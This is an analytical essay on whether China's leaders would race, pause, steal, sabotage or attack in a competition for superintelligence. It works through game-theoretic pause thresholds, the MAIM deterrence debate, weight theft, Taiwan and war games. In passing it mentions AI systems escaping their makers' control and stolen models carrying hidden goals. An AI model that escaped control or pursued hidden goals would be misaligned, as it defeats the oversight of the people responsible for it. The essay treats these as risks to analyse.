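- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
- The safety level, s, is the chance that the winner keeps control of its AI. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races, which means a 15% risk.
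- The cost of lost control, C, is how bad that outcome is compared with how good a safe win is. At C = 2 it is twice as bad.

If both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

and the laggard with probability 1 − P. If only one side races, it gains speed equal to 0.15 of capability. With s₁ for a state's own safety level and s₂ for its rival's, the state's expected payoff is

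(chance of winning) × [s₁ − (1 − s₁)C] + (chance of losing) × [s₂(1 − W) − (1 − s₂)C]

The second bracket matters because a state can lose the race and still suffer from the winner's mistake.

Each state has two thresholds for C. Above the lower one, it pauses if the other side pauses. Above the higher one, it pauses even if the other side races. Writing B for (1 − s)/σ, where s is a racing state's safety level, the laggard's thresholds are

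to join a pause: C = W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1

to pause alone: C = sW/(1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × P − 1

For the frontrunner's thresholds, 1 − P replaces P.

Suppose Δ is 0.2, σ is 0.1 and W is 1. If both pause, the laggard wins 12% of the time, so pausing is worth 0.12 to it. If it races while the frontrunner pauses, it wins 38% of the time, and racing is worth 0.38 × (0.85 − 0.15C). The two are equal when C is about 3.6. The same method gives the other thresholds:

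| Situation | Frontrunner joins a pause above | Frontrunner pauses alone above | Laggard joins a pause above | Laggard pauses alone above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Δ = 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 0 | 1.35 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Δ = 0.2, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0 | 0.65 | 2.2 | 11.2 |
| Δ = 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 3.6 |

When the two sides are level, both race if C is below 1.6, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a trust dilemma, where it is stable for both to race or for both to pause. If C is above 8.9, each side pauses whatever the other does.

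With a gap of 0.2, both race if C is below 1.35. Above 3.6 both pause. In between, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". These are the payoffs at C = 2, with China as the laggard:

| | United States pauses | United States races |
|---|---|---|
| China pauses | China 0.12, US 0.88 | China −0.26, US 0.53 |
| China races | China 0.21, US 0.51 | China −0.20, US 0.45 |

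Whatever the other side does, the United States does better by pausing and China does better by racing. The United States would probably win anyway, so it doesn't need the extra risk. If both do so, the chance of disaster is about 6%, because China wins only 38% of the time and loses control in 15% of those cases.

### What the thresholds imply for China

China's leaders would have to fear losing control much more to pause alone than to join an American pause. In the main example, they should join an American pause if they think loss of control is more than 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, but they should pause alone only if they think it is more than 16.4 times as bad. The second threshold is higher because, if China pauses while the United States races, the risk of disaster falls only from 15% to 14.6%, while China's chance of winning falls from 12% to 3%.

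An American pause would not guarantee a Chinese one either. If C is between 1.35 and 3.6, China would use the pause to catch up, as many American opponents of a pause expect. But the model also predicts that the United States would pause anyway in that range, and it hasn't. American leaders may put C lower, think that China is closer, or care about things the model leaves out.

China would be more willing to join a pause if coming second were more tolerable. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, a safe loss is worth 0.3 instead of nothing, and China's threshold for joining a pause drops from 3.6 to 2.2. A believable American promise to share the benefits and leave China's government alone might have this effect. China's choice depends on W as its leaders see it, and the public evidence suggests that, at least until early 2026, they thought China could recover from coming second. Since then they have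 allowed much stronger warnings about loss of control, but no official has said how bad loss of control would be compared with losing to the United States.

Greater uncertainty helps at least as much. When σ doubles to 0.2, the threshold falls to 1.6, because cutting safety has less effect on who wins.

The threshold rises as China falls further behind, from 1.6 when the two are level to a maximum of about 4.2. A distant laggard risks little by racing, because in this model its AI is dangerous only if it wins. But it also gains little. With a gap of 0.5 and C at 2, racing against a paused frontrunner improves the laggard's expected payoff by less than 0.01, compared with 0.09 at a gap of 0.2. The model leaves out the cost of racing. If it included data centres, or the sanctions that a broken agreement might bring, a distant laggard would probably give up.

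Abraham and colleagues' rule suggests the opposite, because it assumes that both states bear the danger as soon as either accelerates, even if the careless one loses. If accelerating raised the chance of winning from 2% to 5% for a state that is far behind, the left side of the rule would be only 0.03 × 8 = 0.24, so even a small c would deter it. Whether falling further behind would make China more reckless therefore depends partly on whether a losing project could still cause a catastrophe.

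These thresholds cannot be applied directly to the real gap, because nobody has worked out what value of Δ corresponds to a lag of three or eight months, or to having a fraction of America's computing power. A gap of 0.2 means only that the lead is slightly larger than the 0.15 a laggard can make up by racing alone.

### If a pause meant stopping

In this model, a state that pauses keeps working at full safety, and therefore more slowly, so it can still build superintelligence first. In the main example, the United States wins 88% of the time if both states pause, so China has an obvious reason to reject a joint pause. The United States can also pause alone and still beat a racing China 62% of the time.

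The results change if pausing means stopping work on superintelligence. If both sides stop, the present situation continues, and if only one stops, the other builds superintelligence first. Suppose each side values the present at 0.5, halfway between victory and defeat. Racing while the other stops is worth 0.85 − 0.15C, so each side would agree to a joint stop if C were above 2.3, however large the gap between them. If China's leaders valued the present more highly, at 0.7, they would agree if C were above 1.

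But neither side would stop completely while the other raced, because it would give up any chance of winning and still face the same 15% risk. This rules out the outcome in which the United States pauses and China races, and leaves a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, as in the August post. Being behind therefore gives China a special reason to reject a slowdown, but much less reason to reject a complete stop.

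### If the risk were not the same for everyone

Roussel and colleagues chose 15% based on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The figure applies to whichever racing state wins and stays the same whether one or two states race.

That is probably too simple. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a race leaves less time for safety research at every level of capability. If they are right, China could make an American superintelligence more dangerous just by putting pressure on American companies. Suppose the risk were 15% with one racer and 30% with two, and the odds of winning stayed the same. China would then do better to pause even if the United States raced, once C was above about 0.35 rather than 16.4. No other change considered here makes so much difference. The added risk would give China a selfish reason to stay out of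 a race it was likely to lose.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that even an enormous shared danger deters nobody. In Tan's model the first state to deploy AGI pays a cost I for a prize worth V. The AI is safe with probability π, and a disaster costs each state D. If the winner takes everything, the two states can expect:

first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

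second: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out. Going first is better whenever πV exceeds I, however large D is. With π at 0.85, I at 1 and D at 10, states compete to deploy once the prize is worth more than 1.2, although deployment has a positive expected value only above 2.9. Tan calls the range between 1.2 and 2.9 the "suicide region".

The mathematics is right, but the states in Tan's model can only deploy first or let the rival deploy, with the same chance of disaster either way. They have no option in which neither deploys. The model therefore describes the last days of a race better than the decision to enter one.

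Tan also considers states that trust their own engineers more than their rival's. If Chinese leaders thought a Chinese AGI had a 90% chance of being safe and an American one had an 80% chance, going first would be worth an extra 0.1 × D. At D = 10 that is 1, equal to the cost of deployment. The more they feared disaster, the more reason they would have to race. Some Chinese writers already blame loose American regulation for AI systems that have escaped their makers' control. If the leaders trusted American engineers more than their own, the same calculation would favor holding back.

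### If the race lasts for years

In Roussel and colleagues' model, each state chooses once, but real governments could watch each other and change their minds. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower six months behind that initially gets 81% of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, this help shrinks as the gap closes, and the follower needs 12 months to catch up. This delay would make cheating at the start of a pause less tempting for China.

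The temptation would grow if both countries kept adding computing power. After two years, the follower in Gan's example could catch up in 5.7 months, which would leave the leader much less time to notice and respond. A voluntary agreement stops being sustainable after about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much. These figures come from a scenario, not measurements of either country. In the model, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, even at the start. China's shortage of chips might therefore make a pause last longer by slowing any Chinese cheating.

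*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows that the side that is behind can race without undermining cooperation. The paper models two companies, though Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, the danger depends on how far the most capable AI is ahead of safety research, so the follower doesn't increase the danger while it is catching up. In the cooperative equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up with the leader, which may slow down or stop to wait. After that, both advance only as fast as safety research allows.

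Whether the leader waits depends on the danger, which Fudenberg and Koh measure as a rate of disaster, adjusted for how the danger grows during a race. In one numerical example, there is no lasting cooperation if this rate is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, both cooperation and an all-out race are stable, and above 1 only cooperation is. So China might reasonably race to catch up and then hold back. But the United States would have to let it catch up, and American export controls are meant to prevent that.

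Secrecy makes this kind of cooperation harder, since a side that hides its best models can build up a lead before the other responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) supports Fudenberg and Koh on this point. When the danger is high, the companies in its model want to stop if and only if their rivals do. If they can't observe each other well, each holds out in the hope that the other will stop first. Armstrong and colleagues found that information made a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model choose only once and can't respond to what they learn.

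### If leaders care about themselves

These models treat a state as one person whose interests are the nation's. In Roussel and colleagues' main example, a safe American victory is worth 0 to China and loss of control is worth −C. For most Chinese people, C would be very large, because living in a world dominated by the United States is far better than dying. But C might be close to 0 for a leader who expected to lose power, and perhaps life, in either case. Racing would then be the better choice for that leader whatever the United States did.

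Winning could also be worth more to a leader than to the country. A reader of the August post pointed out that superintelligence might determine whether a particular person dies of old age or lives for a very long time. Xi is 73, and in September 2025 a live microphone picked up his telling Vladimir Putin that people might live to 150 this century. Saying that this affects Chinese policy would be speculation. Xi also has a personal reason for caution, since a superintelligence that was safe for China could still help a rival overthrow him.

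Leaders may not weigh the danger as these models assume, either. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people play a simple race. A safe move took a player forward one step and an unsafe move one and a half. Unsafe moves also increased the player's own risk of a setback after winning or drawing, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference.

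Players made more unsafe moves after their opponent had made one, and when they were behind. The researchers had not planned to test for these effects, and the effect of being behind was statistically significant in only one of their two fullest analyses. The players were also not heads of government, and the risks they took affected only themselves. But if China's leaders behaved the same way, a visible American slowdown would restrain them more than warnings about loss of control.

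## What else could China's leaders do if they were losing?

If China's leaders decided that they couldn't win a race, they could still follow the United States at a distance, steal its best models, try to disable its projects, or go to war over the factories that make its chips. China is already following, and this works well as long as progress is fairly slow. The violent options might achieve more, but they would make sense only to leaders who were nearly certain that an American superintelligence would ruin them.

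### Following the leader

A follower can learn what works from the leader's experiments. Chinese laboratories read American papers, copy successful designs, hire researchers trained abroad and distil stronger models by training their own on the outputs. This spares them many of the leader's failed experiments, which helps explain how they keep up with a fraction of the computing power.

Distillation is the most disputed of these methods. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, but American companies forbid competitors to distil theirs. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that MiniMax was responsible for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges with Claude, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for only 150,000. It also said that MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within a day of its release. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek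 of distilling its models too. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused groups based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless.

Following the leader works only while the leader reveals something worth copying. A company whose AI was improving itself would probably keep the best version for its own research, so Chinese laboratories couldn't train on its outputs. Short delays would also matter more. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times the human pace. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a three-month lag would equal 30 months of progress at the old pace, and an eight-month lag nearly seven years.

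China could also pursue the wrong kind of AI. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* points out that if China's many sceptics about language models are wrong, the country might be putting its scarce chips into other kinds of AI when an American company builds superintelligence.

### Open models and robots

A Chinese laboratory that doesn't have the best model can still release the weights of a good one for free. Doing so wins foreign users, who may come to depend on Chinese technology, and makes it harder for American companies to charge high prices. When DeepSeek's R1 alarmed investors in January 2025, Nvidia lost 17% of its market value in a day. But the shares recovered within months, and American companies went on to spend more than ever on AI. Open release also costs a laboratory revenue and lets its rivals study the model. And having millions of users for a weaker model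 wouldn't protect China from an American superintelligence.

China is stronger in robots. It installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, according to the International Federation of Robotics. This could matter a great deal if factories were the bottleneck. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, argues that AGI would not bring dominance automatically, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at an acceptable cost. Even if a country got superintelligence second, it might be the first to use it to build a million drones.

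Hendrycks and colleagues expect a nation's economic power to depend on how capable its AI is and how many chips it has to run that AI, since AI agents could do much of the work that people do now. If that is right, China could have plenty of robots but too little computing power to direct them well.

Selling the robots abroad may also get harder. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025), a newsletter by a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a security study of the G1, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese firm Unitree. The researchers found that every five minutes the robot reported its condition to servers that seemed to be linked to China, without the owner's explicit consent. Foreign governments that fear spying, or fear that an AI could take over such robots, have good reason to keep them out.

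### Stealing the weights

China's leaders could also try to steal the weights of an American model, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without paying to train it. Theft would give China the model itself rather than the imitation that distillation produces, and could very quickly erase a lead in models. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, judged in April 2025 that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to.

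The best-known cases show that Chinese buyers want American AI secrets and that model weights can leak, but they don't show that Beijing has a frontier model. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets for the benefit of China. The files he stole described Google's AI chips and the software that ran its supercomputers. They would have helped someone build a data centre, but they didn't include a model. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages but, according to the company, not into the systems where it builds its AI. The weights of Meta's first Llama model reached the public internet about a week after the company began sharing it with researchers, and in 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a Mistral model. Neither leak was the work of a Chinese spy, and neither model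 was the best of its time.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, imagines China stealing an American AI model. China's leader becomes convinced of AI's importance in mid-2026, merges the country's leading laboratories into one effort and begins to concentrate its chips at a single huge site beside a nuclear power station. Chinese intelligence then has to decide when to steal a model. If it takes the current one, the Americans will tighten security and it may never get a better one, but if it waits, they may tighten security anyway. In early 2027 it steals the weights of a newer model, and the American president responds with cyberattacks on the Chinese site. China still doesn't catch up, because it has far fewer chips.

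The scenario's events were chosen because they seemed plausible, so they aren't evidence that China would behave this way. By late 2026, there was no public sign that Beijing had merged its laboratories. But the scenario does illustrate the main limit on theft, which is that China would have less computing power to run what it stole. If China could run 10,000 copies of a stolen AI researcher, the United States, with roughly seven times the computing power, could run about 70,000, and its lead would start to grow again. China might have to steal every new version, each time from a more suspicious victim. If the AI had hidden goals, China's copies would have them too.

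American strategists are also considering theft. Writing for CNAS, Jacob Stokes recommends that Washington prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first. He thinks China's alleged record of taking American technology would justify this. A Chinese leader could easily use a similar argument to justify stealing from the United States, particularly if the alternative seemed to be war. One defender of sabotage, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, counts theft as a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two states.

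### Threatening to disable American projects

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage already restrains both countries. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction (MAD) that kept nuclear powers from attacking each other in the Cold War. A state is in danger if its rival builds a superintelligence, whether or not the rival can control it, so it will try to disable any project that comes close. Since each side can expect this, neither should dare to try, and superintelligence would arrive later or by agreement.

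The theory depends on AI projects being easy to damage. The largest ones rely on a few huge data centres, which nobody can defend against hypersonic missiles. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and could cost several hundred billion dollars, and spies or hackers might still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating steps, from espionage through covert interference, open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres to threats against targets unrelated to AI. They want governments to agree on these steps in advance, put data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that an attack on one project doesn't turn into a general war.

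MAIM ought to appeal to a country that is behind, which would only have to sabotage the leading country's project, not match it. But AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that MAIM, unlike nuclear deterrence under MAD, doesn't depend on the threat of retaliation. A government practising MAIM would have to attack first, because of what it believed about another country's research.

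Those beliefs could easily be wrong. Wildeford and Delaney see no line in AI development that is as easy to recognise as a nuclear strike. The United States could advance in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war, and it might hide a project or spread it across many sites. Even with good spies, China might not be able to tell how dangerous a new model was. Their comparison with nuclear deterrence builds partly on *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*, a 2025 commentary by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND.

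Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement, which spies could watch for. He expects this stage to last for months, which would leave time to interfere. David Abecassis replies in *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) that this is the latest point at which a state could react. Some researchers think the process could go too fast for anyone to notice and respond. The line would also be blurry, because companies already use AI in their research a little more each month. An earlier line would be hard to draw, because a model that programs well is useful both for ordinary software and for building the next model. Inspections would help, but Abecassis finds the argument for them circular, because a state would have to threaten an attack to get inspectors in and would need inspectors to know whether an attack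 was justified.

Sabotage might also achieve too little. Developers check a model's performance throughout training and can go back to a saved copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. American AI runs on different kinds of hardware owned by several companies, so an attacker would probably miss most of it. Abecassis concludes that sabotage would delay a project without stopping it, and that delay alone is unlikely to deter a government that expects to win world dominance. China would then have to threaten something worse, which would bring back the risk of war.

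Such threats may not be believable. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, and a missile strike on American soil would be more dangerous. China's leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to the risk of a nuclear response. Delaney, writing alone, is less dismissive, arguing that an unclear red line can still deter, as NATO's uncertain response to Russian aircraft does, and that a state shows how serious it is by escalating slowly. In AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja add that no government could trust a rival's promise to use a superintelligence peacefully.

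Delaney is unusual in putting numbers on the whole argument:

| Step | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down and doesn't risk a world war | 60% |
| All three | 25% |

These are one analyst's guesses. The first looks high for now, since China's leaders have reacted calmly to the American lead. But it was a forecast of what they will come to believe, and their warnings about AI have become much stronger in 2026.

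A long exchange of covert sabotage would probably leave China behind. Suppose China starts three months behind and each side's attacks halve the other's speed. China would then need six months to reach the United States' starting point. The United States might also do more damage, because attackers increasingly rely on AI models, and the best American ones were far ahead of Moonshot's in the July hacking tests. Sabotage would help China most if it slowed American projects more than Chinese ones, which seems unlikely while the United States has the better AI.

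Delaney expects Washington would escalate if China raced ahead while sabotaging the United States. Washington would be more likely to accept a slowdown if China slowed down too. So China might do better to use the threat of sabotage to start negotiations than to try to win with it.

### When would a preventive attack tempt Beijing?

A preventive attack is the extreme form of sabotage, in which a state uses force now because it expects its rival to be too strong later. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in which AGI might lead to such an attack and concluded that war was unlikely in absolute terms. RAND later published the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*.

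In the final version, which Clark quotes at length, the temptation depends on four factors. The table below applies them to China as the possible attacker. Its last column is an inference from Beijing's public behaviour, not a finding of the study.

| What matters | An attack is more tempting if | Beijing's probable view |
|---|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | It will be large, fast and lasting | Until at least early 2026, that China could recover from coming second |
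| How well force would work | It would stop the rival's project for good | Uncertain, and probably only a delay |
| What force would cost | The rival can't or won't hit back hard | Possibly a nuclear war |
| How likely conflict is anyway | War or extreme demands look inevitable | Deep distrust of Washington, but continued summits and talks |

An attack is most likely when all four conditions favour it, and at present perhaps none clearly does. A simple example shows why the second matters so much. Suppose China's leaders think a nuclear war would be twice as bad as American domination, and that an attack would carry a 10% risk of such a war. That risk is as bad for them as a 20% chance of domination. If an attack would halve the chance of domination, they would do better to attack once they think domination is more than 40% likely. If it would cut that chance by a tenth, they would do better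 not to attack, even if they were sure that domination was coming.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add a psychological reason for doubt. Leaders who have never seen a superintelligence are likely to dismiss the idea as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them attacking a nuclear power over something that looks like ordinary business. But Rendall and colleagues also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would become much more likely if the other side's AI were visibly in an intelligence explosion. In the example above, the leaders' estimated chance of domination might then jump past 40%.

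The American response to China's nuclear programme gives some reason to think China's leaders would hold back from an attack. In the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling the programme, as Hendrycks and colleagues mention. The United States was far stronger than China and faced no Chinese nuclear retaliation, but it held back, and China got its bomb. China would be the weaker side, attacking a country that could destroy it.

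Burdette and Demelash also found that a state would be more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. China is more likely to be the target of such an attack than to launch one. If the United States had the only AGI, it might use force to stop China from building its own. CNAS already wants Washington to rehearse when and how it might stop a Chinese AGI, and Stokes includes strikes on data centres among the options. Such strikes have a precedent, since Iran hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

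The study's main remedy is to spread AI computing over many protected sites with spare capacity, so that no single attack could stop the work. China's planned national network of scattered data centres would be hard to destroy but worse than one giant site for training a very large model. A Chinese leader who feared an American strike would therefore have to choose between a faster project and a better protected one.

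### Taiwan's chip factories

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's, so the United States depends on factories close to the Chinese coast. China also depends on them, though less openly. Most of its smuggled Nvidia chips were made there, and Huawei obtained large numbers of TSMC-made parts through another company until TSMC cut off the supply in 2024.

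China could deny Taiwan's chips to the United States by invading or blockading the island, but it could hardly expect to capture the chip factories in working order. They need machines from the Netherlands, chemicals from Japan, constant maintenance and thousands of engineers who might flee or refuse to work. The machines' makers can also reportedly disable them remotely.

This would work slowly. The chips in American data centres would keep running, and TSMC's newer factory in Arizona could make some more. If America's computing power would normally triple every year and all new supply stopped, the United States would have 58% of what it had expected after six months, and 11% after two years. China would also need time to catch up. If it started with a seventh of America's computing power and doubled its own every year while America's stood still, this would take about 2.8 years. So a war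 over Taiwan would be useless against an intelligence explosion already under way. It would help China most if superintelligence were still several years off, but then its leaders would have less reason to be desperate.

Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would nevertheless make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. One plausible reason is that export controls have weakened China's interest in keeping TSMC's factories running, which was strong as long as China could buy their best chips. A Chinese general can now argue that a war would hurt the United States more. If China's leaders feared that American AI would make an invasion impossible within a few years, they might also decide to act before then.

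Both arguments are about incentives, and there is no sign yet that either has changed Chinese plans. The Party claimed Taiwan decades before anyone worried about AI. The army's 2027 goal, which American officials link to being ready to invade, dates from 2020, two years before ChatGPT. A war would also bring sanctions and endanger China's own imports of chips and memory, and China might lose. The more the United States needs Taiwan's factories, the more reason it has to fight for them, which should make Beijing more careful. The race probably raises the risk of war somewhat, mainly by giving each side another reason not to back down in a crisis that began over something else.

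A war over Taiwan could also affect the AI race. Delaney observes that attacks on AI data centres in the United States would seem much less outlandish if fighting had already broken out over Taiwan. A government that would never start a nuclear crisis over a training run might well add data centres to its targets once it was at war.

### What happens in war games

Nobody can observe a real contest over superintelligence, so some researchers have run role-playing games. The best known is *Intelligence Rising*, in which teams play governments and AI companies over several imagined years. A 2024 paper by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues draws on 43 games run over four years. The facilitators' impression was that races made the game world unstable, that players often signed international agreements which then came under strain, and that good cybersecurity mattered a great deal.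 These impressions don't show how often losing teams turned to force.

Abecassis reports that in *Intelligence Rising* and a game based on *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese teams commonly used covert sabotage against each other's AI projects. This slowed both projects but stopped neither. In the games Abecassis knew of, even unrestricted spying, cyberattacks and military strikes had never halted AI development. Abecassis admits that the sample is small. If it is representative, players seem to be tempted by force but usually disappointed by the results.

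RAND has run crisis exercises from the American side. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report that participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first state to achieve it recommended a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Others were more cautious, depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. Burdette and Demelash similarly find that whether leaders would attack depends heavily on their beliefs about AGI.

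This is weak evidence of what Beijing would do. The people who play China in such games are mostly not Chinese officials, and they bring their own ideas of how the Politburo would act. They also know that nobody will die, and a day-long game rewards bold moves more than years of patient delay. The results also depend on the rules. If the designers assume that superintelligence brings victory, a losing team has a strong reason to gamble, and if they make sabotage weak, it will fail. The games are more useful for finding moves that planners had overlooked than for predicting which move a real government would choose.

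### Riding it out

China could also prepare to survive an American superintelligence without trying to stop it. Mueller, one of RAND's early critics of MAIM, proposes such a strategy for the United States with Frelinger in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026). They recommend making the country's AI industry harder to disrupt and developing ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons, whatever course the technology takes. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* similarly proposes resilience, along with mutual restraint and assurances, instead of threats to attack.

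To ride it out, China would protect its nuclear forces in the ways Fearon suggests, repair the software behind its banks and power grids, and store chips and spare parts. Most of this would be useful even if superintelligence never arrived. Beijing could do it without knowing how close the Americans were to building it, and it would alarm Washington less than an attack would, although more and better-hidden nuclear weapons would still worry American planners.

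Resilience would do more to give China time than to make it safe. It could keep a small American lead from becoming decisive, but it might fail against a very large lead, and it would offer little protection from an AI that had escaped everyone's control. It also takes years of work before the crisis begins. If the government waited for proof of an intelligence explosion, it would be too late for slow, defensive measures, and the measures it could still take quickly would be the most dangerous.

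## Does competition itself decide what governments build?

What China's leaders want may hardly matter. According to one common argument, a government that believes its rival is building superintelligence will build it too, whatever its leaders hope for or fear.

Imagine that spies tell Xi's successor the United States is two years from superintelligence. A successor who wanted national glory would build it to win. One who cared only about keeping the Party in power would build it because an American superintelligence could bring the Party down. Even one who disliked AI and wanted nobody to build it would go ahead, because Chinese engineers would have some control over a Chinese system and none over an American one. All three would see the race as a prisoner's dilemma. A leader who refused could expect colleagues to call him naive, and perhaps to replace him.

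Niall Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. He thinks only financial and physical limits constrain either race. If he is right, states under similar pressure should build similar things and start soon after a rival does, and a change of leader should make little difference. If leaders' choices matter more, different leaders should make different decisions under the same pressure.

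Competition could determine what governments build in several ways. Two governments could frighten each other into racing. American talk of a race could start one that China had not planned. Rival companies and provinces could also lead the state into a race.

### Two governments that frighten each other

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make its rival less safe, so the rival responds in kind. AI could easily create such a dilemma. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes and missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. The two sides can therefore disagree about who is ahead, and a careful planner will assume the worst.

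Intentions are also hard to judge, since the same data centre can train a chatbot or a hacking tool. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals, notes that the Pentagon has made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. China's leaders could see Anthropic's efforts to beat OpenAI as part of an American plan to dominate China.

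Export controls have already set off a spiral of this kind. Washington describes them as a defence against a more dangerous Chinese army, while Beijing sees them as an attempt to keep China weak. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American officials take harsher measures to keep their lead and a cornered China looks for leverage, possibly over Taiwan. China has already found some leverage in rare earths, metals that foreign makers of motors and missiles need. It restricted exports of them in 2025, and in a truce that autumn Washington suspended some of its newer restrictions on Chinese firms.

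Competition can unintentionally lead to more competition. An article in Lawfare argues that a country that races ahead in AI often speeds up its competitors, because AI knowledge leaks so easily.

Neither government has consistently behaved as if its survival depended on AI. Rendall and colleagues do not see in AI the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on chips. The Trump administration agreed to sell China H200 chips, and Chinese officials turned some of them away. If the two governments were terrified of each other's superintelligence, Washington probably wouldn't have agreed to sell the chips, and Chinese officials probably wouldn't have turned any away.

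### A race made in America?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who together with Loke argued that China isn't racing to AGI, calls the supposed race "the most dangerous fiction" in a book chapter of that name. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the chapter's central point, that a race "needs at least two competitors trying to win". Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West and don't match how people in China describe their aims. Many of the story's promoters benefit from it, through investment or lighter regulation. On this account, the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies, and the danger is that China's leaders will come to believe the story and join in.

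*When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, looks at how technology companies spread the idea. A companion article in Transformer gives many examples. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Opponents of a 2024 California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety said it would let China take the lead. In its 2025 advice to the White House, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used China to argue for looser copyright rules.

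Americans have also used the same story about a race to justify opposite policies. Under President Biden, officials who feared a Chinese AGI restricted chip sales. Nvidia, which sells the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology, and President Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American products. Both administrations believed in a race, but each was free to decide what winning meant, and their different answers suggest that leaders matter.

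People who promote the idea of a race to superintelligence could profit from it and still be right. Rendall and colleagues compare them to earlier lobbies that exaggerated foreign threats, but accept that some probably believe what they say. In October 2026, the researchers concluded that only Washington seems to be promoting the idea, and that Beijing may feel compelled to race if it becomes widely accepted. This conclusion relies heavily on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work, so it does not independently confirm that work.

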